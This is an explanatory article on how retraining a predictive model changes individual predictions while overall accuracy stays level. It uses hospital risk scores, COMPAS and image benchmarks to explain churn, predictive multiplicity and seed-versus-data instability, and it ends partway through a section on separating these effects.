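# Stable accuracy, changing predictions: how retraining a model alters individual decisions, and how to measure, report and handle it

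## What is compared when a model is retrained

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses the known facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will need emergency care, lenders to estimate who will miss payments, and chemists to choose which molecules to test. Most organisations eventually retrain their models, which means using the data again, often with newer cases added, to produce a replacement. The replacement may perform just as well on average and still give different answers for many individual cases. Instability is the general name for such differences between one training and the next. It matters most where someone acts on each answer, such as by phoning one patient and not another or by turning down a loan.

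### From a record to a decision

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, built a typical model of this kind from Stanford's hospital records. On the first day of each month, they converted each adult patient's age, gender, diagnoses, procedures, medications and tests on file into numbers, along with how long ago each item had occurred. They labelled each past record by whether the patient had an emergency admission in the next 30 days. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, the simpler of the two types they used, has one weight per item; it adds up the weights that apply to a patient and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A neural network passes the record through several layers of such sums and has far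 more weights to adjust. Either model's output is the patient's score.

One way to turn a score into a decision is to set a threshold, so that patients at or above it qualify for an intervention and patients below it do not. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. The right threshold is a medical judgement, and clinicians from different countries proposed values from 5% to 40%.

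The other way is to rank all patients by score and take the top K, where K is fixed by how many the staff can handle. A patient can then drop off the list because someone else's score went up, whereas with a threshold only the patient's own score matters.

A score can change a lot without changing the decision, while a small change near a cutoff can change it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives the example of two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions but put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. Those two scores lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%, but would lead to different decisions at a threshold of 30%.

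### A hospital with 10,000 patients

A hypothetical hospital programme uses a model to score each of its 10,000 patients for the risk of an unplanned admission in the next six months. The model's yes-or-no predictions are correct for 90% of them. Nurses phone high-risk patients to offer support. In one version of the programme, they phone everyone whose score is above a threshold. In the other, they have time for only 200 calls, so they phone the 200 patients with the highest scores.

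THIS Institute's *AI-identified clinical coaching in urgent and emergency care* describes a real programme of this kind in North East London. Software searches routine hospital data for people likely to need unplanned care within six months, and trained coaches then support them by phone. UCLPartners' *Adopting innovations and scaling them fast* reports that the programme has coached more than 5,000 people so far and is on course to pass 11,000 by March 2027.

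A place on the list can make a difference to a patient's care. Cohen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a case-management intervention for reducing emergency attendance on primary care*, analysed 363 patients around York whom a risk algorithm had picked out, 253 of whom got regular 15-minute calls from a health coach over six months. The calls did not change overall use of primary care, but the coached group had a 26% lower rate of referral to secondary care than the control group. (The company that supplies the coaching is among the study's affiliations.)

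### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the estimated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with scores near 20% should go on to have the event.

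A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then come close to the threshold for advanced surgery. Accuracy is the crudest of the three, since it gives a missed admission and a needless phone call equal weight. Van Calster and colleagues leave it off their list of essential measures for medical models. But it is easy to work with, and much of the research on instability relies on it.

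Accuracy, AUC and calibration are all summaries over a population. An accuracy of 90% means that 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 predictions are wrong, but not which patients they concern. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients have an admission, the AUC is the proportion of 16 million pairs (2,000 times 8,000) in which the patient with an admission is ranked higher, so one patient can rise in the ranking while another falls with no net effect. A group of 500 patients with scores near 20% stays just as well calibrated if 50 of them are replaced by 50 others with the same total number of admissions.

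### Runs, seeds and bootstrap samples

Most reasons for retraining a model are routine. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) lists new features (the model's inputs), additional training data, and improvements to the model or the learning algorithm. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) adds quantisation, which stores the model's weights with less precision. A hospital may also retrain on a schedule, every quarter for example, so that the model keeps up with recent patients.

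A pipeline is the data preparation, model type, settings and training method that together turn training data into a model. A run is one complete training of a pipeline, and it yields one model.

Two runs of the same pipeline on the same data can produce different models. Training a neural network starts from random weights and feeds it small batches of cases in random order. A common technique called dropout also switches off random parts of the network during training. The random seed is the number that determines all these random choices, so two runs with the same seed should match. They don't always, because parallel calculations on modern hardware can finish in a different order each time. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained each of their models ten times, changing only the seed. The lists of highest-risk patients changed between runs, although the usual performance measures hardly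 moved.

"The seed" is shorthand for several sources of randomness that do not all have the same effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied them separately and found that, in several cases, random starting weights produced a wider spread of accuracy than data order or dropout did. The size of this effect depended heavily on the dataset.

Retraining with a new seed uses the same data, but the hospital could easily have had somewhat different patients on file. Researchers simulate this with bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is a dataset of the same size as the original, drawn at random from it with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. Training a model on each of many bootstrap samples shows roughly how much a prediction depends on which patients were in the data.

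A more familiar use of bootstrap samples is to estimate uncertainty about one model's average performance. Van Calster and colleagues drew 1,000 of them from their test patients to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for ADNEX's AUC of 0.91. The model stayed fixed and only the test patients varied, so a narrow interval is no evidence that a retrained model would make similar predictions for the same patients.

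### Where the idea came from

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, described how very different models can fit the same data about equally well, before most of the current terms for this existed. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear regression that uses five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many of them fit the data within 1% of the best one but differ on which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. In Breiman's own experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions, again with about equal error. Breiman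 called this "instability", but was mainly concerned with its effect on explanation. If many equations fit equally well, an analyst has little reason to believe what any one of them implies about causes.

Cormier and colleagues considered commercial software, where a team launches one version of a model after another. They defined churn as the share of cases on which two models predict a different class. Some of these changes are wins, where the new model corrects an old mistake, and some are losses, where it gets wrong a case the old model got right. Suppose the old model has 90% accuracy and the new one 91%. Churn can be as low as 1%, if the new model only corrects old mistakes, or as high as 19%, if it corrects all of the old model's errors (10% of cases) and makes new ones on another 9%. Cormier and colleagues wanted fewer losses, which disorient users and make real progress harder to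 detect, so they proposed a training method that pulls the new model towards the old one.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shifted the question to individual people. If the best model has error L\* and the stated tolerance is ε, the near-equivalent models are those with error at most L\* + ε, which the literature calls a Rashomon set. Predictive multiplicity occurs when near-equivalent models give conflicting predictions for the same case. The paper's smallest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that each get a different group wrong and the other three right. All four have 75% accuracy, the best any linear classifier can do here. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and all four do not agree on any case.

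The researchers then looked at COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants, with rearrest as the outcome. They considered all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best accuracy. The one that disagreed most with the most accurate classifier gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one classifier in the set gave the opposite prediction, so their prediction depended on the choice of model. Both figures are worst cases, because the researchers searched for as much conflict as possible. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, the figures were 7% and 10%. Ordinary retraining is probably closer to this than to the exhaustive search.

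D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning cases set aside from training. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed. In one experiment, they trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 US patients, using five seeds for each of three kinds of network. All 15 performed similarly on ordinary test data. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of each entry and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, with most of their flipped decisions occurring at different points in the patients' records. Differences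 between models that perform alike on familiar data may therefore appear only when conditions change. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, notes that Breiman had already run a small version of the experiment.

Churn and predictive multiplicity overlap but are not synonyms. Churn compares a particular model with its successor, whatever the reason they differ; the successor may be trained on new data and be clearly better. Predictive multiplicity concerns all near-equivalent models for a prediction problem, including many that nobody will ever train. A large set of near-equivalent models does not guarantee that their predictions conflict. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) makes this point about Rashomon sets, and Marx and colleagues illustrate a case in which two equally good classifiers rely on different variables but agree on every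 training case.

There is some evidence that multiplicity helps to anticipate churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that near-equivalent models often disagreed on most of the cases whose predictions changed after an update.

### Error, drift and the other churn

Businesses also use "churn" for customers who leave, and "churn prediction" usually means estimating which customers will cancel. That meaning is unrelated to the one used here, although retraining a customer-churn model can also change its individual predictions.

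Instability is also different from error. If two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions for a patient, one of them must be wrong, but models that agree can all be wrong. For example, every run might give a low score to a patient who has an emergency admission a month later. The hospital also has to wait six months to learn which predictions were wrong, whereas it can count churn on the day of retraining because it needs only the two sets of predictions.

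Drift is a change in the population or in how staff record it, such as an ageing catchment area or a new laboratory test. It can lower the accuracy of an unchanged model. Instability can appear even when every record stays the same, as in the ten runs at Stanford. D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar line between underspecification and a mismatch between the training data and the place of use. They argue that if mismatch were the whole problem, two identically trained models should show the same defects. Drift and instability will often change the hospital's call list at the same time, because the hospital retrains partly to keep up with changes in its patients. Scoring the same 10,000 records with the old and new models removes the change in patients from the comparison. The remaining differences come from the models, and they include the effects of whatever the new model learned from the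 newer data.

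## Why accuracy stays level while individual predictions change

When two models give yes-or-no predictions for the same cases, every changed prediction is either a win or a loss, so over n cases:

- change in accuracy = (wins − losses) / n
- churn = (wins + losses) / n

Suppose the hospital retrains its model and scores the same 10,000 patients with the old and new versions. The new model corrects 260 old mistakes and makes 240 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 90.2%, because the 240 losses cancel all but 20 of the wins. Churn is 5%, or 500 patients. Anyone who looks only at accuracy sees the 20 and misses the 500. (A significance test can tell whether a surplus of 20 wins is more than luck, but it too concerns the surplus.)

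With three or more classes, a retrained model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which adds to churn without changing accuracy.

### How much churn two accuracies allow

Churn cannot be smaller than the difference in accuracy, because that difference is wins minus losses, while churn includes both. Churn also cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, because every win requires a mistake by the old model and every loss a mistake by the new one. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves this upper limit for any number of classes. For models with 90% and 91% accuracy, churn must be between 1% and 19%, as in the earlier example. For two versions of the hospital's model with exactly 90% accuracy each, it can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, or from no patients to 2,000.

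The more accurate two models are, the fewer cases they can disagree on. If both are 99% accurate, they can differ on at most 2% of cases. Below that maximum, though, accuracy does not indicate how much churn to expect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 91.66%, give or take 0.12 points, and pairs of runs disagreed on 7.96% of the test images. When they fixed every random choice and trained on ordinary processors, whose calculations repeat exactly, churn fell to zero and accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.76%.

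### Each patient's chance of a "yes"

The limits do not explain why wins and losses are nearly equal. Looking at one person's predictions over many runs of the same pipeline makes the reason clearer. Let q be the share of runs that predict "yes" for that person. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regressions on different random samples of the training data from COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants. At one extreme, all 100 models predicted that a defendant would reoffend, so q was 1. At the other, the models split about evenly over a defendant, so q was near 0.5.

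If each training run has probability q of predicting "yes" for a patient, two independent runs can disagree in two ways: "yes" then "no", or "no" then "yes". Each has probability q(1 − q), so the expected flip rate is 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5, 18% when q is 0.9, and 2% when q is 0.99.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have q = 0.5 and the other 9,000 get the same prediction in every run. Two runs will disagree on an average of 500 patients, so expected churn is 5%. Each run also gets about half of the 1,000 right, whatever their true outcomes. If the model correctly predicts 8,500 of the other 9,000, its average accuracy is 90%.

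Accuracy barely changes between runs because the results of many independent coin tosses mostly cancel out. The number of correct predictions among the 1,000 patients has a variance of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250, so its standard deviation is about 16 patients, or 0.16 percentage points of accuracy across all 10,000. About 95% of runs would have an accuracy between 89.7% and 90.3%.

The same calculation works for any mix of patients. The variance of accuracy is the sum of q(1 − q) over all patients, divided by n². Since q(1 − q) is half of a patient's expected flip rate, the standard deviation of accuracy is √(churn / (2n)). Accuracy therefore varies less in a larger population, even though individual predictions change just as often. With a million patients in the same proportions, churn would still be 5%, or 50,000 people, but the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.016 percentage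 points.

### Flips that happen together

This calculation assumes that whether a run is right about one patient is independent of whether it is right about another. The steadiness of accuracy depends on that assumption, but expected churn does not, because it is just the average of the flip rates. If half of the runs were right about all 1,000 unsettled patients and the other half were wrong about all of them, churn would still average 5%, but accuracy would be either 85% or 95%, depending on the run. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of the 1,000 would raise the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.16 to about 0.52 percentage points.

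Flips that happen together can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the scores of all the 1,000 patients cross the threshold together, and 500 of these patients are later admitted. A run is right about 500 of them whether it predicts "yes" for everyone or "no" for everyone, so overall accuracy is 90% either way. The hospital would notice the change only because the nurses would have 1,000 more calls to make after some retrainings than after others.

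*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) tested the independence assumption by training one type of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 0.145 percentage points, and the observed figure was 0.149. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks were right about the first and 60.7% about the second. Independent errors would mean that 21.97% were right about both, and 21.83% were. An earlier version of the work, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), reports the churn after long training. Two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the images, so the invented hospital is close to a real case.

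When Jordan cut training from 64 passes through the data to four, errors on different images no longer varied independently. Independent errors would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 points, but the observed figure was 0.56. Some of the briefly trained networks were better than others across many images at once.

A second check uses figures from Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each, and recorded each run's accuracy and the agreement between runs. The table applies √(churn / 2n) to five of their yes-or-no tasks.

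| Task | Test cases | Churn | Predicted standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Observed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 408 | 7.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| SST2 (is a film review positive?) | 872 | 1.9% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
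| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage correct?) | 4,848 | 23.8% | 0.50 | 12.21 |

Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the close matches are partly luck. On MultiRC, by contrast, the share of correct answers that the model identified averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Four ordinary runs and one that always predicted "no" would produce about that result. A failed run like that shows up in accuracy because it changes thousands of predictions in the same direction, so it is easier to notice than ordinary instability, whose flips go in different directions.

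### Why some patients flip and others do not

A patient's prediction flips when the threshold lies between the scores from two runs. How often this happens depends on how far the patient's average score is from the threshold and how much the score varies between runs. Suppose the hospital's threshold is 20% and a patient's scores across runs are roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The flip rate is 50% if the patient's average score is 20%, about 27% if the average is 23.5%, and about 4% if the average is 27%. For a patient who averages 60%, the prediction will almost never flip, even though the score varies just as much.

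This also gives a rough formula for churn. If patients are spread evenly around the threshold, the expected number of flips is the number of patients per point of score multiplied by the average gap between a patient's two scores. With 125 patients per point and an average gap of 4 points, about 500 patients flip, the same 5% as before. Setting q = 0.5 for 1,000 patients was a simplification; in practice, q rises gradually from near 0 well below the threshold to near 1 well above it.

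Bhojanapalli and colleagues relate churn to the same two quantities. They define distance as the gap between the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up, and they expect churn to fall if that gap widens or if predictions vary less across runs. They also found that the probabilities themselves differed substantially between runs, so churn did not come merely from tiny changes in near-ties. A case some way from the threshold can therefore flip if its score is noisy enough.

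The unsettled group can be large. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on samples of the COMPAS data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which by the flip-rate formula means that at least 18% of the forests gave each of them a different prediction from the majority. Nearly a quarter of the people in the test set had a self-consistency close to 0.5, the minimum.

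### Ambiguous labels, small samples and flexible models

Some patients with similar records have different outcomes. If half of a group with similar records are admitted, a good model should score all of them near 50%, which puts them close to a 50% threshold. With a 20% threshold, the patients close to it are instead those in groups where about one in five is admitted. Mixed outcomes can also make scores noisier, because a model that fits its training data closely may follow the outcomes of whichever similar patients that data includes. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) offers indirect support. Its method replaces each training label with a softer one that takes account of neighbouring cases' labels, and this often reduced churn more than the alternatives while improving accuracy.

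A small sample makes scores noisier even when the labels are accurate. If the hospital has records of 100 patients similar to a new one and their true admission rate is 20%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 400 similar patients, the standard error falls to 2 points. The error depends on the number of similar patients, so a large dataset can still be a small sample for someone with a rare combination of conditions.

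*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) argues that any sensible learning algorithm should give stable predictions across seeds once it has enough training data. It is less clear how much data is enough. Across the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, the correlation between the logarithm of training-set size and agreement between runs was only 0.41. MultiRC was among the least stable tasks despite having more than 27,000 training examples.

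Flexible models add another source of noise because they can fit the same data in many ways. A regularised linear model, which penalises large weights, has a single best solution, and training reaches it whatever the seed. In Jordan's experiments, the accuracy of such a model had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. A neural network has many good solutions, and a tiny change can lead training to a different one. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After long training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, almost as many as two networks with different seeds. Simpler models can still disagree because of differences in the data, as the logistic regressions in the COMPAS example did over one defendant.

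### Does disagreement reveal the error rate?

The hospital knows its churn long before it knows the outcomes, so it would be useful if churn could estimate the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that it sometimes can. They trained pairs of image networks and compared each pair's disagreement rate with the networks' error rates. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. For networks trained on different images, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%. Under the general limits, churn could have been anywhere from zero to about twice the error rate.

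Their explanation is a form of calibration that applies to votes across runs rather than to one model's scores. The votes are calibrated if, among patients for whom a share q of runs predicts an admission, a share q do have one. Suppose q is 0.3 for 1,000 patients, so that 300 have an admission. The average run misses 70% of those 300 admissions (210 errors) and wrongly predicts an admission for 30% of the other 700 patients (another 210), for a total of 420 errors. Two runs disagree on each patient with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so on average they disagree on 420 patients. The two numbers match at every value of q, so error and churn are equal overall.

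The flip rate and the error rate are not equal for each patient. All 1,000 patients have a flip rate of 42%, but those with an admission get a wrong prediction in 70% of runs and the others in 30%. If the votes are calibrated, no patient can get a wrong prediction in every run. The invented hospital has 500 patients who do, which is why its churn of 5% is only half of its 10% error rate. Churn can be lower than the error rate in real pipelines too. On QQP, Zhou and colleagues' runs had an error rate of 8% and a churn of 4%. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) reports churn of 8–22% on nine chemistry datasets, below the error rate on every one.

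Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the reasoning is circular, because checking whether the votes are calibrated requires the labels that disagreement was supposed to replace. Assuming calibration is also risky. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and worsened further on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data resemble the training data. This suggestion is least useful to a hospital that retrains because its patients have changed.

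Disagreement may still be useful for comparisons. Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, also found poor calibration on two altered image collections, but rankings by agreement between models nearly matched rankings by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. So there is decent evidence that error tends to rise with disagreement, but much weaker evidence that the two are equal in a new setting.

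### "Harmless" for whom?

The full title of *Calibrated Chaos* calls variation between runs "harmless and inevitable". The arithmetic above supports "inevitable" if votes are calibrated. Churn then equals the error rate, so the standard deviation of accuracy is about √(error / 2n). For a model with 10% error and 10,000 patients, that is 0.22 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the variation almost perfectly. Without calibrated votes, variation is not inevitable. For example, a pipeline with no randomness gives the same predictions every time, however many are wrong.

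The claim that this variation is harmless rests on a different experiment. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. There was almost no relationship, and the best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. After removing the variation expected from independent errors, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points across seeds. If a team retrains repeatedly and keeps the model with the best test result, that model's lead is therefore mostly luck.

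Retraining sometimes does change overall accuracy. When Jordan adapted the language model BERT-Large to MRPC 1,000 times, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, so some runs really were better than others. The standard deviation was also higher on altered images, at 0.257 points on a collection of sketches compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Jordan does not know why. The choice of run might therefore also affect overall performance at a hospital whose patients no longer resemble those in the training data.

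Even where all runs are equally good, the variation between them lowers their accuracy. In the group of 1,000 patients with q = 0.3, an average run makes 420 errors, but predicting "no" for everyone would make only 300. Jordan saw the same effect in networks trained without the usual random shifts and flips of the training images. Their average accuracy was 87.5%, but combining many networks' predictions gave 91.2%. Jordan calls the variation "harmless" only in the sense that it doesn't make one run better than another, even though each run would be more accurate without it.

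Among patients with the same q, those for whom a particular run predicts "yes" are no more likely to be admitted than the rest, because the randomness in training is unrelated to their health. In the group with q = 0.3, one run might pick 300 patients for a call and the next a largely different 300. On average, each set contains 90 of the 300 patients in the group who will be admitted. The hospital has no reason to prefer either set, yet the choice of run determines whether a patient who is in only one of them gets a call. Measuring accuracy can't settle whether this wrongs the patient, which is an ethical question.

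## Choosing which retrainings to run

A single trained model gives each patient only one score, so to estimate flip rates, the hospital has to train its pipeline several times and compare the results. The estimate depends on what the hospital changes between runs. The same logistic regression can look perfectly stable when only the seed changes and very unstable when the training data change.

### Setting up the comparison

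The first step is to fix the test cases, so that every run scores the same patients. The hospital can use its 10,000 current patients. Their outcomes are still unknown, so it also needs a second fixed group, made up of past patients with known outcomes, to check each run's performance. None of these past patients' records should be used in training. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, split a collection of retinal scans by image rather than by patient and found that 76–78% of the test images came from patients who also had an image in the training data.

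Next, the hospital should set the tolerance for counting runs as equally good. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define this tolerance in terms of test loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities most heavily. The hospital could instead use accuracy, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points between runs, so the best and worst of 100 runs would typically be about 0.8 points apart by chance. A much narrower tolerance would reject sound models, but one point is strict enough to catch a failed run, such as a network that always predicts "no". The hospital would never use such a model, so it should report failures separately and leave them out of the churn calculation. It should also choose the tolerance before training, so that it can't pick one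 that excludes inconvenient runs.

The hospital then decides what to vary and runs the retrainings. Each run should repeat the whole pipeline, including any automatic choice of variables or settings. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) trained a random forest on data from 752 heart-attack patients. Its scores differed from those of versions retrained on bootstrap samples by an average of 1.9 percentage points. When they instead set aside 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest, the average difference rose to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to train it. Retrainings that skipped the recalibration step would not have shown this increase.

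The result is a table with one row per patient and one column per run:

| Patient | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| B | 18% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| C | 55% | 71% | 62% | 48% |

With a threshold of 20%, only B's decision changes, although C's scores vary the most. The table should hold scores so that the hospital can apply any threshold, or pick the top 200, without retraining. Even with 100 runs, it has only a million numbers. Each column also needs a note of its seed, training data, software versions and machine.

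Rows must be matched by patient identifier rather than by position. Daga and Ramu studied whether networks trained with different seeds tend to "forget" the same training images, meaning that they classify an image correctly and later get it wrong. An earlier version of their study matched images by row number, although the same row held different images for different seeds. The correlations were between 0.002 and 0.137, so they concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. Matching the same results by file name gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. They suggest checking that a run correlates perfectly with itself, but matching by position would also pass that check unless someone shuffled one copy first.

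### What each kind of retraining can show

| What changes between runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random seed | How much does a patient's result depend on chance in training? |
| Resampled training data | How much does it depend on which past patients were on file? |
| Newly collected data | How many results will change at the next update? |
| Model type or settings | How much does it depend on the analysts' choices? |
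| Hardware | Would another machine produce the same model? |

Resampling usually means drawing bootstrap samples. Riley and Collins insist that each sample be as large as the original dataset, because instability depends on sample size. Training one model on each half of the data would exaggerate the instability of a model trained on all of it.

A bootstrap sample only roughly approximates new data. If the hospital has five years of records and adds one more quarter, the old and new training sets share about 95% of their records, far more than two bootstrap samples do. For a simple average, the variance of the change would be about a fortieth of the variance of the difference between two bootstrap samples. A complex model won't follow that figure exactly, but bootstrapping could greatly overstate the effect of adding a small number of similar patients. It could also understate the effect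 of an update, because resampling old records cannot reproduce drift. Training on the records available at the end of each past quarter, and scoring the same patients each time, approximates real updates more closely.

Hardware needs only a small test. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes work in which fixing the seed and other random components gave identical results on one machine but not on another. Two runs with the same seed, one on each machine, will reveal whether this happens. (Running an already trained model at a different numerical precision can also change its scores, but involves no retraining.)

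### Does the seed matter as much as the data?

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five machine-learning tasks, with 200 runs for each source. Resampling the data changed measured performance the most. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. The separate effects did not add up to the total, because the sources interact.

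This is weak evidence about individual predictions, however, because Bouthillier and colleagues measured average performance and drew new test cases whenever they resampled the training data. On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling was about as large as the random choice of test cases would produce. The relative effects of the data and the seed on a patient's score could therefore be quite different from their relative effects on average performance.

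Miller and Blume trained each type of model 100 times and scored the same 10,000 test cases each time. They changed the training data in one set of runs and only the seed in the other. They did this with 500 training cases and again with 5,000.

They simulated their first dataset, so they knew each case's true risk. It had five predictors, two of them pure noise, and about half the cases had the outcome. The models ranged from a logistic regression with six adjustable numbers to a two-layer neural network with 33,841. They performed similarly overall. With 500 resampled training cases, average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%, and with 5,000 it was about 74% for every model.

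The score spreads differed much more. The table gives average spreads, in percentage points, for cases with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just below the decision threshold of about 53%. The two logistic regressions differ only in how they were trained. One used a deterministic method, which gives the same result every time, and the other used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of cases.

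| Model | 500 cases, new data | 500 cases, new seed only | 5,000 cases, new data | 5,000 cases, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| One-layer network | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Two-layer network | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume's figures for 500 cases do not support their conclusion that, in highly flexible models, the seed alone can cause about as much instability as resampling the whole training set. Changing the data gave the two-layer network a spread 3.6 times as wide as changing the seed did. For cases with a true risk between 50% and 60%, the range that contains the threshold, the network's flip rate was five times as high with new data (40%) as with new seeds (8%).

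With 5,000 cases, the claim is more reasonable. The network's spread was 15.4 points with new data and 9.3 with new seeds, and the flip rates were 17% and 11%. The gap narrowed because the extra data reduced the effect of new data much more than the effect of new seeds. But the two spreads in the table are closest for the stochastic logistic regression, at 11.4 and 10.5 points, and that model is not flexible. Its seed-only spread was also wider than the two-layer network's. A logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution, so the variation between seeds must come from a training method that does not reach it precisely. For a simple model, switching to a deterministic method removes that part of the instability.

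The second dataset came from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart-attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. Neural networks again had wider spreads than logistic regression under every condition. The widest spreads were among patients whose predicted risk was well above the decision threshold of about 7%, so many of them would have been classified as high-risk in every run. Miller and Blume present the GUSTO-I spreads only in a graph, so the effects of seed and data are harder to compare precisely.

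Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used the same trial to show how much a larger training set can reduce instability. They trained a penalised logistic regression on all 40,830 patients and then on only 500, and compared each model with 500 bootstrap versions. For a patient with an estimated risk of 20%, the bootstrap scores ranged from about 15% to 25% with the full data and from about 0 to 80% with 500 patients. The AUC was 0.80 for the large dataset and 0.82 for the small one, so it did not reveal the difference in stability. A hospital with few records should therefore first examine the instability caused by its limited data. If a hospital has many records and uses a neural network, the seed may account for a substantial part of the remaining instability.

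### Separating the two effects

Miller and Blume's seed-only figures come from one training set at each size, and the network might have been more or less sensitive to its seed with another set of 500 cases. A crossed design avoids this limitation by training the network with several seeds on each of several data samples.

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) gives the basic equation. For one patient's score:

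total variance = average variance between seeds on the same data + variance between data samples after averaging over seeds

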